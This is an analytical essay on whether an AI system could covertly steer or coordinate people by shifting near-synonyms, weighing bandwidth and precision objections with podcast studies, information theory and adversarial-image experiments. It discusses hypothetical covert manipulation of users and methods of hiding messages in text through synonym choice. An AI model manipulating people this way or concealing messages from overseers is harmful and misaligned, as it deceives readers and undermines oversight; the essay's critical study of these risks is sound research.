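# Can subtle shifts in vocabulary coordinate human action? The bandwidth and precision objections

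## The argument and the concepts it uses

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose between near-synonyms in almost every sentence they write. Suppose an assistant with hundreds of millions of users has written "cup" and "mug" about equally often, and after an update it writes "mug" nearly every time. Its factual claims stay the same. Few users notice the change, but some may start to say "mug" slightly more often themselves. Some people worry that a very capable AI system could use similar changes, with more carefully chosen words, to steer humans covertly and even get many of them to act together. One objection is that word choice carries too little information to specify an action. Another is that people's responses to it vary too much.

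The scale and the drift in vocabulary in the example are both realistic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of the model GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced this unplanned habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit spread to the other responses too.

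There is also some evidence that users would fail to notice. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot covertly instructed to prefer one synonym of each pair (for instance, "mug" over "cup"). When asked an open question afterwards, only 15 players mentioned the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

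### Lexical steering and open persuasion

Lexical steering means influencing people by changing word choice while the stated facts, claims and requests stay the same. The steerer is the system that chooses the words, or whoever controls it. A reader is anyone who reads or hears the result. Lexical steering can be accidental, as it would have been if the goblins had changed what anyone thought or did.

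Suppose a resident asks an assistant about the town council's plan to close the library. The assistant could say that the council will vote on Tuesday on a plan to "close" the library, or it could say "shut" instead. Both versions report the same facts. If the assistant adds that the closure would save hardly any money, it makes a further claim, and if it suggests going to the meeting, it makes a request. Both additions are open persuasion, which the definition excludes. The definition also excludes leaving out an inconvenient fact, because the stated facts then differ.

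The line between changing the wording and changing the claim is a little blurry. "Shut" is perhaps a shade harsher than "close", and "axe" is harsh enough that some readers would take it as a verdict on the plan. Counting "axe" as the same claim in other words gives lexical steering more power only by broadening its definition. The two objections are strongest against the strict version, in which a careful reader would agree that both texts say the same thing.

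An open persuader can name the act it wants. "Come to the library at seven on Tuesday" gives the place, day and hour in eight words. A steerer confined to near-synonyms cannot say this, so evidence that chatbots can persuade people through argument does not show that they could achieve the same results through vocabulary alone.

### Versions of the worry

Most of the published concern is about slow and diffuse effects. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer expect people to adopt chatbots' linguistic habits and warn that this may distort their sense of the world. Yakura and colleagues, who link the spread of words such as "delve" in unscripted speech to ChatGPT, describe a few large providers' capacity for "latent cultural influence at scale". They point out that millions of people talk to a single source when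 they use a chatbot, and ask which more important associations and habits of thought might spread the same way.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same process part of a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, including changes in language, without any AI system making a coordinated bid for power. AI systems already influence language by suggesting phrasings to writers and by conversing with people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change until societies have too little time to develop resistance to harmful patterns.

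Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes an accidental version in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He worries about the whole world talking to one model that, without any intention, "subtly convinces you of something." *Role Reversals*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, warns of a deliberate version, in which governments and political strategists use AI-generated language to sway public opinion.

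None of these writers describes a system that uses its choice of synonyms to get particular people to do a particular thing at a particular time. The bandwidth and precision objections address that much stronger claim. Someone could accept both objections and still share the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, since a culture can change for the worse without anyone specifying the outcome.

### Four targets of rising difficulty

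"Steering people" can mean at least four things, and the library shows how far apart they lie.

1. Moving an average attitude. The townspeople come to think slightly worse of the closure, taken all together. It does not matter which of them change their minds.
2. Raising the rate of one act. More residents sign a petition against the closure. Again it does not matter who signs. The number of signatures is an additive outcome, a result that depends only on how many people act, like a vote total.
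3. Getting chosen people to do a chosen act. The two undecided councillors vote against the plan. A thousand extra signatures from other people would not count as success here.
4. Getting them to do it together. Forty chosen residents, most of them strangers to each other, walk into the library at the same hour and refuse to leave. This is a joint act: it fails unless several people each do their own part at the right time. One person who turns up alone goes home again.

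An experiment in which changing a word lowers average support for a policy is evidence that wording can shift a town's overall attitude. It is little evidence that wording can coordinate the actions of the forty residents, which is harder.

Changes in the rate of an act are measured in percentage points (pp), the unit of difference between two percentages. If 50% of residents sign after reading one wording and 52% after reading another, the difference is 2 pp, although the number of signatures rises by 4%. Confusing the two measures can make a tiny effect look large. If "goblin" had appeared in one ChatGPT answer in 10,000 before GPT-5.1 (an invented figure), a 175% rise would have been less than 0.02 pp.

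### Measuring influence in bits

The bandwidth objection is about amounts of information, which are measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Each further bit doubles the number of options, so ten bits settle a choice among 1,024.

The steerer could flip a fair coin before each conversation and write "close" after heads and "shut" after tails. How much could an observer learn about the coin by seeing only whether the reader later signs the petition?

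If readers always sign after "shut" and never after "close", a signature reveals how the coin fell, and the observer learns one bit. If readers pay no attention to the word, the observer learns nothing. Real readers would fall in between, because their decision also depends on noise, such as what their neighbours think, whether they use the library and whether they had a pen. If 75% of readers sign after "shut" and 25% after "close", an observer who sees a signature can be 75% sure that the coin fell tails.

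Mutual information puts a number on this. It is how many bits one variable, such as the reader's act, reveals about another, such as the word. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write it as a subtraction, the uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty that remains after it. With W for the word and A for the act:

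I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A)

Before the observation the uncertainty H(W) is 1 bit. Afterwards the observer faces a 75–25 split, and the uncertainty of such a split is

−0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

By symmetry, the same holds when the reader does not sign, so the act reveals about 0.19 bits about the word. About four fifths of the bit is lost to noise, even though the example assumes that swapping "close" for "shut" makes a difference of 50 percentage points, which is much larger than anyone who studies wording would expect.

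Channel capacity is the highest rate at which information can pass reliably from a sender to a receiver through noise, when the sender can use the words in any proportion and spread a message over many conversations. In the coin example, an even split between the words is already the best, so the capacity is 0.19 bits per conversation. The steerer would therefore need more than five conversations to send each bit of a long message reliably. A short message would take more conversations per bit because capacity, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, describes the limit over many repeated uses.

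One established measure of an agent's influence is its "empowerment", the capacity of the channel from its actions to future states of the world. If the steerer's actions are its word choices, and the relevant part of the world is what readers do, then the bandwidth objection is that this capacity is very small.

But a large capacity would not guarantee control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that mutual information can stay the same even when every outcome is the wrong one. In the town, this would happen with a contrary reader who always signs after "close" and never after "shut". The observer still learns a full bit from each signature, but a steerer that expected the usual reaction fails every time. A steerer that knows about the reversal can swap the words. But if half the residents react one way and half the other, and the steerer cannot tell them apart, the petition collects the same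 number of signatures whichever word the steerer uses, even though each resident's act depends entirely on the word. Precision therefore needs a separate objection, because steering can fail even when the information gets through.

### The two objections

No one appears to have published either objection as a complete argument about word choice, though parts of both have been published. Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Altman in Conversations with Tyler, answered the worry about subtle persuasion by saying that people are "pretty hard to persuade, actually". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, a 2017 paper on systems that only answer questions, contains an earlier idea related to the bandwidth objection. It suggests estimating the smallest size a harmful message could have and allowing only shorter answers, in the extreme case just yes or no. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats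 a person as a communication channel of finite capacity, although there the information flows the other way, from what people want to the feedback they give an AI system. The premises below are reconstructed from such parts.

The bandwidth objection:

Premise B1: To bring about a specific act, a steerer must convey enough information to its readers to single out that act from the other acts they could perform.

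Premise B2: In lexical steering, the facts, claims and requests stay fixed, so the choice between near-equivalent wordings has to carry all of this information.

Premise B3: The information that passes from such choices into what readers do is far less than a specific act requires.

Conclusion: Lexical steering cannot bring about a specific act, and still less a joint one.

B2 follows from the definition, so the dispute is about the other two. When a reader is already hesitating between two acts, B1 requires less than it seems to. An undecided councillor needs only one bit of information, but a resident who hasn't thought of occupying a library would need the idea, the place and the time.

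*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman 2026) models an AI that can only talk. In each round, a person does what the AI's message directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The messages can also raise ε by building reliance. Oberman shows that the person's power never rises, and can fall, as ε grows, assuming that for every action the person could take, some message or random mix of messages directs it. This assumption is easy to grant for an advisor that may write any text, but if a steerer may only exchange "close" for "shut", it is hard to see which message would direct a resident to the library at seven. Anyone who accepts B3 rejects Oberman's assumption for the special case of word choice.

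The precision objection:

Premise P1: To produce one intended result, a steerer must know well enough how the relevant readers will respond to a given wording.

Premise P2: The same wording affects different readers by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

Premise P3: The steerer cannot predict these differences well enough to allow for them.

Conclusion: A change of wording produces a scatter of responses, and the steerer cannot rely on it for the one result it intends.

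Whether P2 is true is a question for experiments. P3 depends on the steerer as much as on the readers, because it concerns what a system could learn about the people it talks to. A very capable system with long records of their conversations might learn a lot.

Defenders of the worry have four replies. A shift too weak to show in any one person could still change a total over a large population. A steerer can fit its words to each reader. A reader who meets the preferred word every day for a year may respond more than one who meets it once. And a steerer that watches how people respond can correct its errors, which engineers call working in a closed loop.

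## Do people adopt words from AI systems?

The simplest effect an AI system's vocabulary could have on its readers is to change the words they use. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from unscripted speech, because people can't paste a chatbot's sentences into it as they can into writing. An author who publishes the word "delve" may have learnt it from a chatbot or may have pasted in a sentence that the chatbot wrote. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) measured a 15% rise in AI-favoured words in news text, and *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) found a rise on a network of question-and-answer sites. Learning, pasting or both could explain these increases.

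### "Delve" on podcasts

The 2026 version of Yakura and colleagues' paper covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. They kept only episodes in which at least two people take turns speaking, then used a classifier to remove those that sounded scripted. The classifier was trained on the judgements of human raters, who listened for hesitations, filler words and self-corrections.

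To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had several GPT models polish human-written texts and compared each word's frequency before and after. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5-turbo, the model most early ChatGPT users talked to, revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold.

Podcasters might have said "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for some unrelated reason. Yakura and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control, an estimate of how often people would have used the word if ChatGPT had never appeared. The method has four steps:

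1. Set aside the words that ChatGPT overuses or avoids, and the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". Speakers who switch to "delve" may drop "explore", and a falling "explore" in the comparison would exaggerate the rise.
2. From the words that remain, pick the 100 whose frequency moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
3. Weight these words so that their average tracks "delve" as closely as possible over the six years.
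4. Follow the same weighted average after the release. The gap between it and the actual frequency of "delve" is the estimated effect.

For science and technology podcasts, the mixture was about 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with small amounts of other words. These words are unrelated in meaning, but the mixture only has to match the past frequency of "delve".

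Thirteen to eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the control. This is a relative increase in a rare word, so the change in percentage points is much smaller. As a check, Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 comparison words in turn as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured. None diverged as far from its own control, relative to how closely the two had matched before the release.

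Other kinds of podcast show less of an effect. The table gives the gap between "delve" and its control in two periods, with the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) in brackets.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
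| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Broad sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

Only the rise in science and technology was clearly distinguishable from chance, though the rise in business was borderline. In the broad sample, the closest of the five to ordinary talk, any rise was too small to detect.

A single word could be a fluke, so Yakura and colleagues ran the same analysis on 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of ChatGPT's preferences, 28 rose relative to their controls after the release and 8 fell. Counting only changes that were credibly different from zero, 13 rose and 2 fell. On average, the 36 words gained about 7% a year more relative to their controls than they had before the release. For the top 10% of ChatGPT's preferences, the figure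 is only about 3%, and the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Speakers seem to pick up words that a model grossly overuses, but to be little affected by its mild preferences. This is a problem for anyone trying to steer people covertly, because people are most likely to notice grossly overused words.

### Why "delve" fell again

The rise peaked around mid-2024 and then reversed. In the most recent six months of data, "delve" was below its control in all five groups, although the interval excludes zero only in the broad sample. Some other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", kept their gains.

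One explanation is that the models changed. When revising abstracts, GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less than people do. Another is that speakers began to avoid the word after the press and social media made it famous as a sign of AI writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours the first explanation for written text. "Delve" spiked in those papers in 2024 and had declined by 2026, but not all other AI-typical words declined with it, as they might have if authors had been trying to hide their use of AI.

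Changes in the models probably don't fully explain the decline of "delve" in speech. GPT-4o, which free users of ChatGPT received in May 2024, still raised the odds of "delve" in an abstract about 40-fold, yet the word began to decline in podcasts at about that time. A changed model could also explain a drift back to the control more easily than a fall below it, because the other words ChatGPT avoided did not become rarer. Both facts would make sense if speakers were avoiding "delve". That would also explain why the broad sample shows one of the deepest falls even though "delve" had hardly risen there, because people can avoid a word they never adopted. Whichever explanation is right, some 18 months of heavy exposure did not lastingly increase the use of "delve".

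### The picture game

Podcasts cannot show that any particular speaker learnt a word from a chatbot. The experiment by Yakura and colleagues, in which almost no one noticed the chatbot's odd vocabulary, was designed to test whether people learn words this way. In each of 12 rounds, a player saw six pictures, questioned the chatbot to work out which one it was describing, and then described that picture aloud. The game used nine pairs of everyday synonyms per player, including verbs such as "repair" and "fix", and the chatbot kept to one randomly chosen set of synonyms.

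During the game, players used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had been using it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had been using its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined future human player, with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Finally, they saw both words and chose the one they preferred, picking the chatbot's word 63% of the time and the synonym 37%. The gap shrank from 44 percentage points to about 36 and then to 26, but it was still large.

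Because the words were assigned at random, the players' existing tastes cannot explain the gap. The set-up does explain part of its size, since a guessing game rewards people for agreeing on labels and a speaker loses nothing by swapping "cup" for "mug". All the measurements also come from a single session, so we can infer little from them about whether anyone was still saying "mug" a week later.

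The chatbot was also unusual because its instructions told it never to repeat a player's synonym, whereas ordinary chatbots readily pick up their users' words. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured this in real ChatGPT conversations. On average, users were 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a common noun if ChatGPT had just used it, and ChatGPT was 44 points more likely to use one that the user had just used. In conversations between people, the increase was 10 to 13 points, so users seem to copy ChatGPT about as much as they would copy a person. Some of the repetition must come from the subject rather than imitation, since anyone who asks a second question about a contract will probably say "contract" again.

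People copy less in other settings. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a map with help from a friendly or a curt chatbot. The users matched a few features of the chatbot's language, but their overall style moved little towards it. Some older experiments found that people match a partner's words more closely when they believe it is a computer. This may not hold for language models, because the people in those experiments believed the computer was limited and unsophisticated (*A model of rational interlocutors*, 2026).

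### A second study of podcasts

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for the same effect in a much smaller collection of speech, 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, most of them about science and technology. About half the words came from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 appeared in the podcasts. Together, those 20 words were about 23% more frequent in the later period, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change.

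Fourteen of the words became more common and six became less common, but only seven of the changes were statistically significant. "Surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" went up, and "realm" and "crucial" went down. Anderson and colleagues note that "align" may have risen only because podcasters were talking more about aligning AI with human values. They also did not correct for testing many words at once, so one or two of the seven changes could be due to chance.

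"Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. This 47% increase is almost the same as the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found in their larger study with a different measure. The increase was not significant, though, because "delve" occurs only about 30 times in the earlier half of the collection and 50 times in the later half, too few to rule out chance.

The two studies disagree about "crucial", which rose relative to its control in the larger study but fell by 25% in the smaller one. This may be partly because the mix of speakers changed. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after, but the number of words differed. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, which could shift the results towards the vocabulary of Fridman and his guests even if no speaker's habits changed.

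Anderson and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the overall rise, because they have no estimate of what would have happened without the models. They think a stronger claim would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated language each one encounters.

### Were the words rising anyway?

Many of the words that chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before 2022. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these words may have been starting to spread rapidly on their own, as "touch base" and "dude" once did. Language models could have picked up the trend when developers trained them to match human raters' preferences, and then amplified it.

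The synthetic control addresses the simplest version of this explanation, that "delve" merely kept rising at its old pace. If so, a control matched to six years of its history should have risen with it. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in each of 28 earlier months. Use of the words in ChatGPT's top 1% did not accelerate at any of those dates. Some of these words may have been about to rise faster in late 2022 for unrelated reasons, but it would be quite a coincidence if they did so together.

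It is harder to rule out that the models only amplified words that were already gaining ground. That would still be an effect of the models, but a much less useful one for steering people, because the system could not choose the direction. The picture game is some evidence against this limit, because the chatbot's word was chosen at random and players tended to adopt it. But the words in the game were all familiar, and the effect only had to last minutes. Neither team tested whether a system could pick an arbitrary word and make a whole population use it more.

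### A habit of wording

The players demonstrably picked up habits of wording from the chatbot, and podcasters probably picked them up from ChatGPT, but neither Yakura and colleagues nor Anderson and colleagues measured a change in anyone's beliefs or actions. A podcaster can switch from "look into" to "delve into" without changing her mind about anything. Hiromu Yakura suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* that the frequency of words can shape how people argue about a situation. That may well be true, but it can't be established by counting how often people say "delve".

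Adopting a word is also different from being steered by it. One resident might turn against the library plan after reading that the council wants to "shut" the building, but never use the word herself. Her neighbour might pick up "shut" from the same assistant, use it for months, and still not care what happens to the library.

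## How much information word choice can carry

A resident who picks up "shut" from an assistant has learnt a word. To join an occupation of the library, she would have to learn a day, a place and an act. Suppose the steerer has in mind one of 365 days, one of 1,000 places and one of 100 acts. That makes 36.5 million possible instructions, and singling out one of them takes

log₂ 365 + log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 100 ≈ 8.5 + 10.0 + 6.6 ≈ 25 bits.

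The numbers of places and acts are invented, but the total doesn't depend on them much. Ten times as many places would add only 3.3 bits, and a steerer that didn't need the act to happen on a particular day would need about 17 bits. The bandwidth objection depends on whether word choice can get anything like 25 bits into a reader's actions.

### What a text can hold

If k near-synonyms fit a sentence equally well, and the steerer has no other reason to prefer one, its choice among them can encode log₂ k bits. The bits from successive choices add up, so 26 choices between two words are enough to encode the whole instruction.

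Some programs already hide messages this way, using a form of steganography, the craft of concealing messages in innocent-looking material. In *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution*, Chang and Clark (2014) give the example "I like biscuits with a cup of tea", where "cookies" could replace "biscuits". If the two words are numbered in alphabetical order, "biscuits" stands for 0 and "cookies" for 1, so the sentence can carry one bit. Sets of synonyms in the dictionary they used average 2.5 to 2.8 words, which allows at most about 1.5 bits per choice.

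Their program changed about two words per sentence, and each change carried at least one bit. At 2 bits per sentence, 13 sentences would hold the instruction about the library, and a text of 1,000 sentences would hold about 80 such instructions. Judges rated the altered sentences less natural than the originals (3.33 against 3.67 out of 4), and one sample contains the phrase "they cost of wider interest to our readers". Newer programs use language models to suggest words that suit the context, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026). *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a way to hide an entire text inside another so that anyone with the secret key can recover it. This is no longer lexical steering, because the model composes the visible text to suit the hidden one, and the visible text's claims do not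 stay fixed.

So a text has plenty of room for an instruction, even if the steerer may only swap synonyms, and it would be a mistake to defend the bandwidth objection by saying otherwise.

### What a reader without the code recovers

A reader of the sentence about cookies can recover the hidden bit only if they know that "biscuits" was the alternative and that alphabetical order decides which word means 0. The sender and receiver therefore need the same list of synonyms and the same coding rule.

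Chang and Clark retell a wartime example in which a German spy sent a message that seemed to be about a blockade and the export of vegetable oils. The second letters of its words spell out that Pershing, an American general, was sailing from New York on 1 June. A name, a place and a date are the kind of content that the steerer in the library example needs to convey. But the spy's contact knew to look at the second letters, and a reader who didn't know this would have seen only the message about vegetable oils.

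Word choice can carry information that is useful to the sender but has no effect on the readers. A town clerk who suspects a leak could send forty people the same report, each with a different pattern of synonyms. Six choices between two synonyms make 64 patterns, enough to give each person a different one, so a leaked copy would identify who leaked it. Chang and Clark mention this use, known as "traitor tracing". The differences in wording give none of the forty readers a reason to act differently from the others.

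Residents and the steerer share a code, namely English. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* describes language in this way, as a code in which a speaker encodes a meaning and a listener recovers an approximation of it. But near-synonyms are nearly equivalent in this code. A resident who correctly decodes "the council will vote on a plan to shut the library" gets the same message as one who reads "close", so decoding loses the distinction that the steerer is using. The remaining difference in tone or association may nudge a reader one way or the other, but it doesn't convey an explicit message.

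Readers who don't know the steerer's private code would have to work it out for themselves. A branch of computer science studies communication between parties that have not agreed on a language. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2012), in *A theory of goal-oriented communication*, trace misunderstanding to this missing agreement. Juba's review of the theory, *Compatibility among Diversity* (2013), dismisses the obvious remedy of learning a partner's codebook as "far too hard to be of use". Under the theory, a communicator can avoid the problem by aiming at an effect on the world instead of at shared meanings. For goals with a definite end point, it can succeed with every partner in a varied group if and only if it has reliable feedback on whether it has reached the goal. The theorem is about computers, but it fits the steerer's position well. A steerer that cannot count on the townspeople to decode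 "shut" would have to watch what they do, as in the closed-loop reply.

### Why later steps cannot restore the loss

On its way from the steerer to the act, an instruction passes through several stages. The steerer turns it into words, the words leave the reader with some impression, and the impression affects what she does. If each stage depends on the instruction only through the stage before it, then

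I(instruction; act) ≤ I(instruction; impression) ≤ I(instruction; words).

The data-processing inequality implies that a reader's act can't reveal more about the instruction than her impression of the text does, however cleverly she thinks about that impression. She can add knowledge of her own, such as where the library is, but she can't recover a distinction she failed to take in. The inequality no longer limits what she knows if she also learns about the instruction another way, such as from a neighbour who tells her the plan.

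The basic inequality allows for no loss of information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys stronger versions that quantify the loss. A step with two possible inputs and two possible outputs that produces the wrong output with probability δ passes on at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it. That is 64% at an error rate of 10%, and 0.16% at 48%. Over several such steps the fractions multiply, so one very noisy step is enough to lose almost all the information, even if the other steps are reliable.

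### A number from barely visible images

An error rate of 48% is about what psychologists would see if a hidden cue moved people from an even split to 52%. Experiments on images provide an example of such a cue, although images are only an analogy for words. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, added faint patterns to photographs. A program had designed the patterns to make neural networks classify the photographs as showing some other object.

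In one experiment, 389 people looked at two copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. One copy might contain a pattern that pushed neural networks towards the label "cat", and the other a pattern that pushed them towards "truck". People had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck, even if the photograph showed an omelette. The faintest patterns changed no colour value by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People's choices matched these patterns on 52% of trials. The choices of a neural network that wasn't used to design the patterns matched them 85.3% of the time.

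To put this in bits, treat the position of the "cat" pattern as the message and the person's choice as what comes out of the channel. The choice is wrong 48% of the time, so the capacity is 1 bit minus the uncertainty of a 48–52 split:

1 + 0.48 × log₂ 0.48 + 0.52 × log₂ 0.52 ≈ 0.00115 bits.

At this rate, 25 bits would take about 22,000 exposures. This assumes that the two cues shift choices in opposite directions, creating a gap of 4 percentage points. If "shut" raises the share of residents who sign a petition from 50% to 52% and "close" has no effect, the gap is only 2 points. Each exposure then carries a quarter as much information, so 25 bits would take about 87,000 exposures.

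A reader could meet 22,000 cues in eight weeks if an assistant fitted two into each sentence and wrote 20 sentences per answer, and she read ten answers a day. The difficulty is that the figure assumes ideal decoding, in which somebody who knows the code records all 22,000 of her small reactions in order and computes the message from the complete record. The reader doesn't do this, so although the instruction would be recoverable from her reactions after eight weeks, she still wouldn't know that she was supposed to go to the library. Repetition reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't teach her the code. Sending each cue to a different person wouldn't help either, because each of the 22,000 people would then have only about a thousandth of a bit.

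Choosing between two pictures is also very different from acting. Suppose that a word sways a resident's impression of the council with 52% reliability, and that her impression predicts what she does with 52% reliability. The word then predicts the act with 50.08% reliability, and the number of exposures needed rises from 22,000 to almost 14 million.

The analogy could overstate how much word choice influences people. The program could adjust nearly 200,000 colour values in each photograph, whereas a steerer can swap only a couple of words in a sentence. The experimenters also asked people directly about cats and trucks when they had no other basis for an answer, whereas a resident deciding whether to sign has plenty of other things to consider. But the analogy could also understate the influence of word choice, because the patterns look like noise to people, while words have associations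 that readers have acquired over their lives.

### Stronger cues

The effect in people may be even smaller than 52% suggests. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people's agreement with networks on earlier kinds of altered image was weak and varied a lot between participants. Agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for details such as the experimenters' choice of images and answers.

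Changes to images can also have a much larger effect than the 52% result. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained in a way that made them respond to images more as people do, and allowed larger changes, though still much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal. They picked the researchers' target animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes designed with an ordinary network had no such effect. If the nine targets are equally likely and wrong answers are spread evenly, 60% amounts to about 1 bit per picture, more than 800 times the capacity of the faintest patterns.

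This is the best evidence in the image experiments against premise B3, the claim that too little information gets through. A system with a good model of its audience found cues that a system with a worse model missed completely, and perhaps a very capable AI could do the same with words. But with the strongest changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. The equivalent in a text would be rewording it so that most readers think it makes a different claim, which the definition of lexical steering rules out. The patterns in the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues are closer to the strict definition, because people who saw a single altered picture could still identify it with relatively few mistakes.

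The table compares these cues with the synonym experiment by Yakura and colleagues, in which players later preferred the chatbot's word 63% of the time, and with a receiver who knows the code. The last column again assumes ideal decoding.

| Who responds to what | Responses that match the cue | Bits per response | Responses needed for 25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, faintest image patterns (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52%, two options | 0.00115 | 22,000 |
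| Neural network, same patterns | 85.3%, two options | 0.40 | 63 |
| People, choice of synonym after the picture game (Yakura and colleagues) | 63%, two options | 0.05 | 510 |
| People, larger image changes (Gaziv and colleagues) | 60%, nine options | about 1 | 26 |
| Receiver with the code, pairs of synonyms (Chang and Clark) | 100%, two options | 1 | 26 |

The first two rows show how much the receiver matters. With the same pictures, a network's choice revealed about 350 times as much about the pattern as a person's did.

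The 63% is more encouraging for a steerer, since it comes from words and is over forty times the capacity of the faint patterns. But the players had passed on the word itself, and someone who has just heard "mug" twelve times can repeat it without a code. To prompt an act, the steerer would also need some link between the word and the act, and would lose more information at that step.

Open speech is much faster than all of these. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. The languages differed widely in speed, but the faster ones carried less information per syllable, and the average rate was about 39 bits per second. At that rate, 25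 bits take less than a second. The measure covers syllables, not meaning, so a real instruction such as "Come to the library at seven on Tuesday" takes a little longer, about two seconds. The 39 bits are also what the speaker produces. Listeners can use that information because they know the language, whereas a steerer's audience doesn't know its private code.

### When the reader already has a plan

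The best reply to this arithmetic is that a signal need not describe an act its receivers already have in mind. Suppose forty residents have agreed to go to the library at seven if the assistant's summary of the council news says "shut", and to stay at home if it says "close". One word is then enough to send them, and it works the first time. Juba describes a similar case in computing, a machine that ignores every message that doesn't begin with the right "magic string". The string can be short because the machine already contains the instructions for what happens next.

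Premise B1 is therefore too strong as stated. The undecided councillor needs only a single bit, and in other cases too, a steerer may only have to pick out one act from the few its readers are prepared to do.

However, the forty residents have both a plan and a rule that connects a word to it. The councillor has only the equivalent of the plan. She has no rule that "shut" means voting against, so her one bit has to reach her through whatever the word suggests. If that works as badly as the faint patterns did, she would need around 870 exposures even at the ideal rate. Having the options in mind cuts the requirement from 25 bits to 1, but it does not reduce the noise.

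A steerer might find people who have both the plan and the rule because they made an agreement, as the forty residents did. Those people exchanged all the details in plain speech, and the assistant contributed only the signal. They know what they are doing, so nobody is steering them covertly. If the assistant itself proposed the plan, it made a request, which is open persuasion. Such arrangements could still be dangerous, since a group could use an assistant's innocent-looking summaries to pass signals that outsiders can't read. But the danger comes from the agreement, and investigators could look for evidence of it in the usual ways.

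The steerer might instead try to instil the plan beforehand through word choice alone, then set it off with a short trigger. This lets the steerer choose when the plan is carried out, but the earlier word choices must still convey all 25 bits of it, because the data-processing inequality applies to a year of exposures as much as to a single one.

The steerer could also search for people who happen to have a plan that some word would set off. Juba explains why a blind search is hopeless. If the possible partners include machines with every possible password, any strategy will take a very long time with most of them unless it draws on some knowledge of the partner. An assistant may well have such knowledge about its users. A resident could have told it that she would join a protest if she were sure that the council had made up its mind. She can tell the assistant this directly, without relying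 on synonyms, so it uses none of the steerer's bandwidth. This makes the reply considerably stronger for a few well-chosen individuals, but the steerer still depends on what they already intend and on finding a synonym that prompts them to act without adding a claim about the council.

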